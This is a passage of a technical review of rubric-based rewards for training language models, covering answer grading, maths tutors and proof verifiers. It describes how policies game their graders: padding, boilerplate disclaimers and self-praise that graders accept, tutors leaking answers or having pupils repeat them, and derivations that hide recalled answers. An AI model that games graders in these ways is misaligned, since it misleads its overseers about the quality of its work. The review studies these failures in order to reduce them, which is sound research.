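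The measured changes fit this explanation. During training, the share of presence criteria met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share met rose most for safety disclaimers, which can be the same on every answer, from 25.6% to 60.4%. For criteria that required a specific factual statement, it rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

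The researchers compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria were longer (correlation 0.53) and contained more false claims (correlation 0.20). They also made more claims overall, and the proportion that were false was unrelated to how many presence criteria they met.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't show that the imbalance caused the decline. Testing that would require training policies on the same prompts with different shares of absence criteria. The study also ran each setting only once, and its reference judgements came from language models, which may make the same mistakes as the training graders.

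### Reducing false credit

A stronger grader addresses false credit directly, and it also reduced the fall in overall quality. In ratings made without the rubric, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader scored 2.26 points below the untrained model, and the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.95 points below. In science, the gap shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31. But even the best of the four trained models, the science model graded by GPT-OSS-120B, beat its untrained version on only 37.6% of prompts. Stronger graders also cost more, which is one reason developers use weak ones.

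Another option is to stop training before false credit does much damage. The training reward is no help in choosing when, because it usually peaks at or near the end. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no grader, the self-internalization gap:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and generate ten responses to each test question.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these responses with the rubric in the prompt.
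3. Remove the rubric and calculate it again for the same responses.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, and average over all the responses.

The gap is normally negative, because the policy is less likely to write these responses without seeing the rubric. A gap of −0.5 means that each token is, on average, about 61% as probable without the rubric as with it. As the policy learns to write such responses without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

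In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 updates of each other. In medical runs with GPT-4o-mini and policies of three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training reward's peak. By this measure, early stopping helps only a little.

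In the same test, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. After training with GPT-4o-mini, its score without the rubric never rose above 0.38. The model could already produce much of what the rubrics required, so training may have mainly taught it to guess what they usually contain.

This is also why the gap can't detect the second failure. It measures how close the policy is to writing for the rubric, even if the rubric is bad. With GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving until the end of training, but the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained medical model.

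Yang and colleagues instead change the reward through rubric dropout, which drops a random share of the criteria at each update and scores every response in a group on the rest. A policy that has learned to produce a tidy bulleted summary is then rewarded for organisation only when that criterion remains.

Let $d$ be the share of criteria ignored, and let $m_j$ be 1 if criterion $j$ remains and 0 if not. As in the earlier formula for advantages, $v_{ij}$ is the verdict on criterion $j$ for response $i$, and $p_j$ is the share of the group that meets it. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, response $i$'s lead over the group is $\sum_j m_j w_j(v_{ij}-p_j)$. If each criterion is ignored independently, this has

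$$\text{mean}=(1-d)\sum_j w_j(v_{ij}-p_j),\qquad \text{variance}=d(1-d)\sum_j w_j^2(v_{ij}-p_j)^2$$

The factor $1-d$ is the same for every response, so rescaling removes it. Dropout therefore leaves an exploit's average reward advantage unchanged but makes the reward noisier, especially for a response whose lead depends on one criterion. A lead that comes from one 10-point criterion has about three times the noise of an equal lead from ten 1-point criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this as the intuition behind the method, not as a proven explanation.

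GPT-4o-mini graded the Qwen3 models' answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their answers to separate test questions, using those questions' own rubrics. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late scores are averages over updates 400 to 600.

| Criteria ignored | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
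| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, ten points higher than the best late score with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop training.

The gains in medicine may be due to chance. Two runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1 late in training, and ordinary training scored 23.2. The 7-point gain in science at 8 billion parameters is larger than the difference between those two runs. But late in ordinary training on science, every response reached the length limit, so cut-off answers may explain part of the low score of ordinary training.

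Dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria all require a step-by-step layout and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, all three are ignored only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and ignores them together, so the reward for that layout disappears half the time. Yang and colleagues report that block dropout scored higher than ordinary dropout in both fields at all three model sizes. However, they ran the medical comparison twice at 4 billion parameters and reported only the later pair of runs, where block dropout led by 2.8 points. In the earlier pair, it trailed by 1.1 points.

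They also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which responses differ. Late in training, its medical score was 27.0, lower than with ordinary training. POW3R might concentrate the reward on criteria the policy is learning to exploit. But the version they tested lacked POW3R's equal shares for each category, which had produced about half of its advantage in Tyagi and colleagues' experiments.

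All of Claude's grading used rubrics, so these results don't show whether dropout helps with qualities that rubrics omit. Dropout ignores criteria at random and can't add missing ones.

### Adding what the rubric omits

Developers can write criteria against known tricks before training. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, He and colleagues noticed that policies fooled the grader by adding irrelevant material and long evaluations of their own answers, so they added criteria that penalise this. Huang and colleagues had also seen a policy praise its own advice as relevant, and the grader accepted this. Such criteria address both self-praise, which earns false credit, and padding, which exploits an omission in the rubric. But a fixed list covers only the tricks that its writers know about.

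Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, instead add criteria during training. At each update, a language model compares eight pairs of responses to each prompt, with one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. The model looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs of reward hacking, and turns them into new criteria. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the original rubric. One such criterion requires the response to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

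The researchers give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them, with the right weights. Let $g_U$ be the average update that true quality would produce and $g_R$ the one that the rubric produces. Then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\sum_{j\ \text{missing}}|w_j|$$

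where the square root measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters $\theta$. The less weight the missing criteria have, the smaller the possible error in the update. This only helps if the new criteria really are part of quality and have suitable weights, which the method doesn't guarantee.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human-written rubrics, with and without additions. AlpacaEval also reports a win rate adjusted for response length.

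| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| With a fixed list of general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| With new criteria, compared with the initial policy | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| With new criteria, compared with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Padding seems to affect human-written rubrics too. They raised the ordinary win rate by more than 16 points but barely changed the length-adjusted rate, so length seems to account for the gain. New criteria raised the adjusted rate by about 2 to 3 points, and the fixed list did nearly as well, but the new criteria had a clearer lead on the ordinary rate and Arena-Hard. Rezaei and colleagues didn't measure reward hacking itself, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from preventing it.

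Criteria that a model writes during training also need checking. In one of the paper's samples, a chemistry question asks about making a compound from glyoxal, but most of the new criteria listed for one version of the method are about protecting neurons. This may be an error in the figure, but if those criteria were part of the reward, they would have rewarded irrelevant answers.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses evolving rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports. Before training, a language model uses search results to write criteria for each question, which apply throughout training. As training proceeds, the same language model reads the policy's reports and the pages the policy found, then adds positive criteria that reward useful findings the rubric doesn't yet cover and negative criteria that penalise faults it sees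 in the reports. For example, if the policy learns to copy passages word for word because this makes its citations more precise, a negative criterion can penalise copying.

To limit costs, the method keeps only the added criteria whose scores vary most between responses. This could remove a useful safeguard. Once the policy stops copying, responses all score about the same on the criterion against copying, so the method drops that criterion. If copying returned, the rubric-writing model would have to detect it again.

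The model's average score on four benchmarks was 53.9 after it learned to imitate GPT-5's reports and 65.6 after reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues also used separate rewards for formatting, searching and citations, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of evolving rubrics alone.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for making few detectable errors instead of for having many merits. The method is for virtual try-on, in which a model generates a picture of a person wearing a particular garment. Many different pictures can be right, so criteria based on one reference picture may be too general or may penalise good alternatives. Counting errors addresses the problem of rubrics that leave out faults. It also means that a second error lowers the reward further, which it would not do under a single criterion requiring the response to be error-free.

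Error counting would be harder to use for text than for images. An image with no visible errors is usually good, but the answer "I don't know" also contains no errors, so a tutor's reward would still need some presence criteria. The grader would also have to recognise the errors. When criteria that penalise errors lowered their model's score, Li and colleagues blamed inaccurate grading. A developer who adds absence criteria to correct an imbalance may therefore also need a stronger grader.

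## Grading a tutor's replies

Whether a tutor's hint came too soon depends on what the pupil had already tried, so researchers who train tutors usually reward a whole conversation instead of a single reply. Training takes many thousands of conversations, so another language model plays the pupil. Three studies have trained mathematics tutors this way, and they differ in how much of the reward depends on criteria for good teaching and how much on what the simulated pupil can do afterwards.

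### Paying for success and charging for telling

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to tutor an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which stayed the same throughout. They chose problems that the pupil could solve between 1% and 60% of the time without help, and scored each conversation as follows:

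1. The tutor and the pupil discuss a problem for up to 16 turns. Sometimes the pupil opens with an attempted solution, and sometimes the tutor starts.
2. The pupil then solves the same problem eight times with the conversation still in view. The share of correct answers is $r_{\text{sol}}$.
3. A judge model reads the conversation under two prompts. One asks whether the tutor gave away too much. The other asks about style, including whether the messages are short and the pupil does most of the talking. The judge answers each prompt twice, and $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if all four verdicts are "accept" and 0 otherwise.
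4. The two numbers give the reward

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}}-1)\,\lambda$$

A single rejection therefore costs λ points. GRPO compares eight conversations about the same problem, with some small extra rewards for correct formatting.

Suppose λ, the penalty for a rejected conversation, is 0.5. A tutor that states the answer, so that the pupil gets all eight attempts right, earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A tutor that only asks good questions, after which the pupil gets three of eight right, earns 0.375, so training favours stating the answer. Once λ reaches 1, a rejected conversation earns at most 0 and can't score higher than an accepted one. Raising λ further widens the gap between rejected and accepted conversations but doesn't change their order.

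In the "hard" variant, the pupil's performance counts only if the judge approves the conversation, and a rejected conversation earns exactly −λ. If the judge rejects all eight conversations, the hard variant reinforces none of them, whereas the ordinary reward still reinforces the one after which the pupil did best, which is probably the one where the tutor told the pupil the most.

The table shows results on 500 new problems. A different judge model measured answer leakage, where the tutor gives away the solution the pupil was meant to find. The pedagogy score comes from *MathTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes a model trained to score teachers' replies.

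| Tutor | Rise in pupil's solve rate (points) | Conversations with leakage | Pedagogy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Hard, λ = 1 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

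Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give the answer away in nine out of ten conversations. A larger λ generally reduced both leakage and the pupil's success, though not steadily. The order of the rewards hardly changes above λ = 1, so some of the variation in those rows may be chance.

When the researchers removed the pupil's success from the hard reward, leaving only the judge's criteria, leakage fell to 3.4% and the tutor scored fairly well on pedagogy, at 3.9. But the pupil's solve rate rose by only 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor. LearnLM, a family of models that Google adapted for teaching, had the best pedagogy scores in the study and the smallest rises in solve rate. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may limit too strictly what it tells pupils. The small rises could also mean that the solve rate mostly measures how much a tutor tells them.

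Neither judge prompt includes a check on whether the tutor's mathematics is right, and the paper's own example of good guidance contains a wrong answer. In the problem, a student means to press the square key on a calculator but presses the square-root key and gets 9. The original number was 81, so the correct answer is 6,561. The tutor says the correct answer is 81, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and asks the pupil for the answer. The pupil says 81 and the tutor congratulates it. The pupil's final score is the only part of the reward that could penalize this error.

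### Grading eight dimensions of teaching

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base nearly the whole reward on criteria and never test the pupil. A judge model reads the finished conversation and scores several criteria under each of eight dimensions. The table shows how a separate evaluator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Before | After |
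|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Explanations, calculations and feedback are correct | 85.7 | 88.6 |
| Leakage control | The answer and key steps don't come too early | 41.1 | 76.5 |
| Completeness | The pupil's mistakes are dealt with and the problem is finished | 92.2 | 94.7 |
| Cognitive load | Messages are clear, short and relevant | 72.3 | 86.9 |
| Socratic guidance | Questions keep the pupil doing the work | 73.1 | 77.3 |
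| Metacognition | The pupil explains, checks and reflects | 37.0 | 82.6 |
| Adaptivity | Help changes when the pupil is stuck | 60.9 | 73.5 |
| Emotional support | The tone is encouraging and mistakes are treated as normal | 90.7 | 93.3 |
| Average | | 69.1 | 84.2 |

A tutoring session also scores zero on every criterion in every dimension if the judge finds that it stopped before it was finished. Without this rule, a tutor could earn points for warmth and good questions even if it left the pupil halfway through the problem.

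In PEARL, a model first breaks the problem into pieces of knowledge, some of which depend on others. The simulator records which pieces the pupil has mastered and updates this record after each turn. The pupil also has a fixed profile covering activeness, perseverance, comprehension, expression and attention. The simulator uses the record and profile to choose the pupil's next action, such as attempting a step, asking for help or drifting off task, before writing the pupil's words.

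The judge takes the pupil's state into account, so the same explanation can count as leakage for one pupil and as good teaching for another who has tried repeatedly and is still stuck. This addresses a weakness of rubrics applied to the reply alone. But the judge has this information because the simulator's designers supplied it, and there is no ready-made list of what a real pupil has mastered.

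Chang and colleagues turn the scores into an advantage by averaging the criteria within each dimension, rounding the result to one of five levels, standardising each dimension separately and averaging the eight results. The rounding stops standardisation from magnifying trivial differences. Conversations with early versions of the tutor grew from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds, so the researchers added a penalty for length. The penalty can have a large effect even though ten extra turns only lower a score of 0.70 to about 0.68. If all eight conversations in a group reach the same level on a dimension, their scores differ only because of length, and standardising makes that small difference count as much as a large one. This may explain why the penalty cut conversations from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. The average score still rose slightly, but guidance and adaptivity fell by 3 to 5 points according to the training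 judge.

About two thirds of the improvement in the table comes from leakage control and metacognition. The evaluator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not fully independent of the training judge, which learned from labels written by Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model in the same family. The two still disagree sharply in places. The training judge scored GPT-5.1 at 84.9 for leakage control, while the evaluator scored it at 51.6.

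Blind comparisons by experienced teachers are better evidence. The teachers preferred the trained tutor's conversations to the untrained model's in 64% of cases and the untrained model's in 31%. They also preferred GPT-5.1 to the trained tutor, by 52% to 38%, although the training judge had scored the trained tutor slightly higher (92.9 against 91.8). The teachers read conversations with a simulated pupil, and Chang and colleagues leave open whether real pupils would learn more from the trained tutor.

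### Testing the pupil on a different problem

Macina and colleagues, who include two authors of the λ study, argue that its measure of success was the source of its trouble. If the pupil retakes the same problem and can still read the tutor's words, a tutor that states the solution gets the highest possible score. The reward for success then pulls towards telling and the penalty pulls away from it, and the quality of the teaching depends on where λ happens to balance them. They set three conditions for a better measure:

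- **Transfer.** The test problem is a variant with new numbers or a new story. If the tutor taught the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the test might ask about 34,034.
- **Only the pupil's notes.** During the test, a placeholder hides everything the tutor wrote. The pupil can use only what it wrote in its own turns.
- **A cost for telling.** Handing over the solution has to lower the reward.

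The pupil attempts the new problem 16 times without any tutoring and 16 times after the conversation. If the share of correct answers rises from $p_{\text{pre}}$ to $p_{\text{post}}$, the learning gain is

$$\Delta=\frac{p_{\text{post}}-p_{\text{pre}}}{1-p_{\text{pre}}}$$

so a rise from 4 correct answers to 8 counts as 0.25/0.75, or a third of the possible improvement. If the share falls, Δ is simply the difference. The reward is Δ, reduced if the tutor's turns or its private reasoning run too long, provided the conversation passes two gates. One rejects false mathematics and the other rejects handing over the solution. Failing either gives a reward of −0.2.

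The researchers trained tutors of four sizes. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, raised its simulated learning gain from 0.22 to 0.29. It gave away the solution in 9% of conversations both before and after training. After training, the two smallest gave it away in 25% and 31% of conversations.

The *MathTutorBench* scorer scored the largest model's next reply above the human teacher's 89% of the time, up from 82% before training, on a set of conversations in which teachers had tutored simulated pupils. On a second set, with real pupils, the rate fell from 84% to 82%. A 4-billion-parameter tutor improved from 30% to 78% on the first set. Some of that improvement probably came from learning to reply at all, because in the training environment the untrained version had used up its allowance on private reasoning and sent the pupil an empty message in 70% of turns.

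These win rates are only as reliable as the scorer. Chang and colleagues compared several scorers with teachers' choices in 300 pairs of conversations. The scorer from *MathTutorBench* agreed with the teachers 50.7% of the time, about the same as chance. It was built to score single replies, so testing it on whole conversations may be unfair.

### Whether the simulated pupil replaces criteria

Rewarding a tutor for learning, as measured by a test, may not remove the need to define good teaching, even though the tutor can use any method. When Macina and colleagues removed one condition at a time from the 4-billion-parameter tutor's training, the test barely distinguished good teaching from bad. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the pedagogy ratings in the table, on a scale from 1 to 5.

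| Training | Simulated gain | Solution handed over | Pedagogy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 |
| With the tutor's words in view | 0.24 | 13% | 3.18 |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 |

(The 13% is unreliable, because 27% of that tutor's turns were empty and an empty message can't reveal anything.)

The four gains are nearly equal, although one tutor gave away the solution twice as often as another. Even untrained or older tutors that gave the answer in 83% to 93% of conversations produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, so much of the pupil's gain seems to come from attempting the problem. The transfer test still mattered, since the tutor trained without it was rated lowest for pedagogy. But each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

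The gates now contain the criteria. The gate on handing over the solution rejects a tutor that states the answer before the pupil does, names the method before the pupil has tried anything, or leaves the pupil only arithmetic to do. A question such as "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling, because it contains the key step. The gate on correctness also rejects a tutor that never addresses a mistake or that asks the pupil to repeat its words. The rule against repetition closes a loophole that some tutors used during development, when they told the pupil the answer and had the pupil repeat it, which put the tutor's content into the pupil's notes.

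An LLM judge applies these rules, so inconsistent grading is a problem here too. With this study's judge and test conditions, the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model leaked in 93% of conversations, compared with the 29% that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had measured. Their trained tutor leaked in 83% of conversations in the new test. The two studies set up their conversations differently, so the judge's strictness may explain only part of the gap between 29% and 93%, but a leakage rate means little without knowing how leakage was defined and tested.

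The studies also define leakage differently. PEARL's judge can accept a direct explanation if the pupil is still stuck after a real effort. The gate never lets the tutor state the answer first, though the tutor's instructions allow it to demonstrate the idea on another example. If a simulated pupil scores about the same under both rules, testing it can't show which rule is better.

The grading now depends partly on how closely the simulated pupil resembles a child. A Llama model makes real mathematical mistakes, but it doesn't get bored or discouraged, and it knows most of the vocabulary of school mathematics. One of the replies to the pupil stuck on 3/4 ÷ 1/2 was correct but used the phrase "multiplicative inverse of the divisor". A child might not understand this, but a language model probably would, so rewarding the tutor for the model's test score would not encourage simpler words.

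The trained tutor's habits reflect what improved its simulated pupil's test score. Requests for justification rose from 9% to 22% of the largest tutor's moves, although no criterion rewarded them. Encouragement stayed at about 2%, because it doesn't raise a Llama model's test score. The tutor also stopped assigning independent work, which would help a pupil over several problems but can't help in a conversation about one. The simulated pupil's scores didn't teach the tutor to encourage pupils or gradually withdraw help. A rubric could reward both, but only if its writers thought to include a criterion for each.

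On another benchmark, the researchers included the grading rubric in existing models' instructions. Claude Opus 4.8's score for rigour, which includes pressing pupils to justify their work, rose from 0.48 to 0.92. The trained 27-billion-parameter tutor scored 0.44 without the rubric and 0.67 with it. The benchmark grades by the same rubric, so the scores with it partly measure how well a model follows instructions. Still, a developer with a good rubric and a strong model should try putting the rubric in the prompt before training.

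### Ratings and real pupils' learning

None of the three training studies taught real pupils, so whether their rewards lead to more learning is untested. Benchmarks that grade tutoring don't test this either. *DeepTutor* (2026) introduced TutorBench (separate from Scale AI's benchmark of the same name), in which each invented learner has a background, a purpose and a list of topics they know well, partly or not at all. Human reviewers check that the profiles are plausible, but no real learners take part in the test.

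Expert ratings track tutors' experience, which is not the same as tracking what pupils learn. In *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025), expert human tutors scored well above novices, and the stronger language models came close to the experts. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) notes that earlier trials, conversely, measured learning but not the qualities of tutoring that might have caused it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research up to August 2026, concludes that tutoring by language models can improve learning, but that high scores for pedagogical quality are not enough evidence that it does.

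LearnLM has been tested in both ways. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports an exploratory randomised trial with 165 pupils in UK secondary schools. Some received mathematics help from human tutors, and others from LearnLM supervised by 17 human tutors. The pupils with LearnLM were better at transferring what they had learned. In the simulated test by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, two versions of LearnLM had raised the pupil's solve rate less than any other tutor, so choosing a tutor by solve rate would have ruled LearnLM out.

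The two results aren't directly comparable, because people supervised the classroom version and the trial compared it with human tutors. They are consistent with expert ratings being the better guide here, but one model isn't enough to establish a link between ratings and learning. Testing for a link would require both ratings and measured effects on pupils for many tutors.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) collected both kinds of data on a larger scale, testing 2,383 students on questions modelled on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Between two tests, each student spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), or roughly 0.38 standard deviations of the gains. Human tutoring raised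 scores by 0.6 points more than AI tutoring. The researchers considered this difference small enough to call the two equivalent overall, but they couldn't establish equivalence for the verbal questions alone.

In a second study, 51 expert tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems and tended to prefer those from Anthropic's models. But among the strongest quarter of students on the quantitative test, four of the five largest average gains came from Google's Gemini models. Northcutt and colleagues call that finding exploratory, and a lesson plan is not a reply to a confused student, so this is only weak evidence that expert ratings don't match students' gains. Rubrics for replies also leave out speed, which may matter. In the quantitative sessions, faster replies went with more messages from students, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice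 with larger gains.

Khan Academy's experiments come closest to testing a single criterion on real pupils. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Khan Academy tests changes to its tutor, Khanmigo, on live conversations. The main measure of learning is whether a pupil who has used the tutor gets the next question in the exercise right without help. LLM judges measure other qualities. The judge for giving away answers missed 29% of the cases that human experts identified, and the judge for mathematical errors missed 41%. Khan Academy corrects its results for these error rates.

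In one experiment, the developers cut back the guidance that a separate mathematics checker passed to the tutor, and the tutor gave away the final answer 85.5% less often. But cognitive engagement, which measures whether pupils reason for themselves instead of just asking for answers, fell by 18%. Udeshi and colleagues attribute this to pupils asking for the answer more often when the tutor withheld it. Their list of statistically significant changes doesn't include success on the next question, though the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect on learning, and one question is a short-term measure. The change would have scored well on a rubric that counted only how often the tutor gave away the answer, even though pupils did less of the reasoning.

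## Grading explanations and written reasoning

People who ask a language model why something is true usually want an explanation, although a tutor sometimes helps most by withholding one. A good explanation should be true, complete enough for its purpose, understandable to its reader and faithful to how the model reached its answer. A response can have any of these qualities without the others.

Suppose someone asks why 16/64 equals 1/4, and the reply is "Divide the top and the bottom by 16."

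| Quality | The reply about 16/64 | What a grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Knowledge of the subject, or a reference answer |
| Complete for the purpose | Enough for checking homework, but too little for a pupil who doesn't know why the division leaves the value unchanged | A statement of what the explanation is for |
| Understandable | Probably, to anyone who can divide by 16 | A description of the reader |
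| Faithful | Unknown | Evidence from outside the text |

With the right information, a grader can judge from the text whether an explanation is true and complete, and can make an informed prediction about whether a reader will understand it. But the grader can't tell from the text whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its answer. For example, two models could both write that 16/64 equals 1/4 because the top and bottom can be divided by 16. One might have done that division, while the other might have recalled the answer from its training data and then added a plausible reason. Since the text is the same, no criterion applied to it can give the faithful explanation a higher score.

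However, a grader can sometimes detect an unfaithful explanation from its text. If the written steps don't lead to the answer, the model must have got it some other way.

### Right answers with broken derivations

This happens often in mathematics, where a program can check the answer separately from the reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Four annotators, helped by an automated first pass, then studied solutions that reached the right answer by unsound reasoning. They found six kinds of fault:

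| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule holds for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct value after some confused working, with no justification | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
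| Harmless error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Miracle steps seem to be recalled answers. To test this, the researchers made the model give a final answer with no working and collected its 64 leading candidates for each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On one of the benchmarks, AIME, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one about 6% of the time. The candidates included the correct answer for 83% of the problems that the model had solved with a miracle step, compared with 63% for solutions with other faults.

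This gives a grader evidence about faithfulness that the solutions alone don't provide. The evidence is indirect, because a model that could have recalled an answer may not have done so. Mang and colleagues call the link to memorisation correlational.

Stronger models made the same kinds of mistake. On 32 problems that the small model had solved only by unsound reasoning, the researchers found faulty derivations behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. They chose problems likely to produce such faults, so the rates would be lower on ordinary ones.

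They then replaced the reward for correct answers with a rubric reward:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rubric for each problem. Its criteria target the known faults, for instance by requiring a solution to check the conditions for each operation, and they have to accept any valid method. The researchers drop problems that Gemini itself gets wrong.
2. Gemini scores a varied set of solutions against the rubrics, from 0 to 10.
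3. A 4-billion-parameter model learns to predict Gemini's scores. During training of the policy, it reads the problem, the rubric and the solution, writes an analysis and gives a score. The score divided by 10 is the reward.

The scores tracked soundness well but not perfectly. Of the solutions that scored 0, 98.2% were false positives, meaning right answers with unsound reasoning, compared with 17.6% of those that scored 10.

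Compared with training on final answers, training with the rubric reward cut miracle steps from 175 to 50 and cases of ignored preconditions from 232 to 113, but harmless errors rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer derivations, which leave more room for mistakes. They argue that the extra length isn't padding, because longer responses were less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24). But hard problems tend to produce long and faulty solutions under any reward, so the correlation doesn't show whether the extra length is padding.

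The paper's main measure is the share of problems solved, where a problem counts as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts has both the right answer and a derivation that Gemini accepts. On AIME 2024, this share rose from 26.7% with the ordinary reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward. Both figures may be too high, because a single wrongly accepted derivation can make a problem count as solved. Gemini's judgments agreed well with those of human experts (an F1 score of 0.90), but if a problem had 200 flawed derivations and Gemini wrongly accepted 2% of them at random, there would be a 98% chance that it accepted at least one. The fall in miracle steps is better evidence that the reasoning improved, because it doesn't depend on a single lucky attempt.

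The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rubrics, because Gemini also supplied the scores and the researchers didn't test a version in which Gemini scored solutions without a rubric.

The rubric reward also doesn't ensure that a model's explanation is faithful to how it reached the answer. A model that recalls an answer and then builds a valid derivation for it would get full marks. The derivation would suit a pupil, who needs an argument that works, but would mislead someone who took it as evidence that the model could solve a new problem of the same kind.

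### Marking proofs and checking the marker

Scoring reasoning separately from results makes faults like these visible. *INSPIRE* (2026) describes a rubric for mathematics that gives up to 3 points for reasoning and 1 for a correct answer, so a correct answer reached through a miracle step would earn the answer point but lose most of the reasoning points. Concrete examples earn 2 more points if they contribute to the argument, or 1 if they only illustrate it.

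A proof has no final answer to check, so the reward has to come from the reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to mark proofs on a three-level scale:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a serious gap

The marking instructions also deny full marks to a proof that relies on a published result without proving it. This stops a policy from replacing a difficult step with a citation.

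The paper calls this grader a "verifier", although its marks can be wrong. To train it, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs and had mathematicians mark a sample. The grader wrote a critique of each proof followed by a mark $s'$, and if the mathematicians' mark was $s$, its reward was

$$1-|s'-s|$$

provided the output had the right format. But this formula ignores the critique. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it divides by zero in line 4. A grader that gives 0 for an imaginary mistake in line 9 earns the full reward, even though its critique would send anyone trying to repair the proof to the wrong place.

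The researchers therefore trained another model to check the critiques. It marks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers multiplied the grader's reward by this mark, so the critique of line 9 gets a reward of 0. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96. However, the same model supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so some of the gain could come from the grader learning to produce what that model marks highly.

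The grader predicted scores as accurately as before. It had been giving some correct marks for the wrong reasons, and comparing its marks with the experts' wouldn't have revealed this.

The policy, in turn, writes a proof and then marks its own work. If the grader gives the proof a mark $s$, the policy gives itself $s'$, and the checking model gives the self-assessment a mark $m$, the reward is

$$0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

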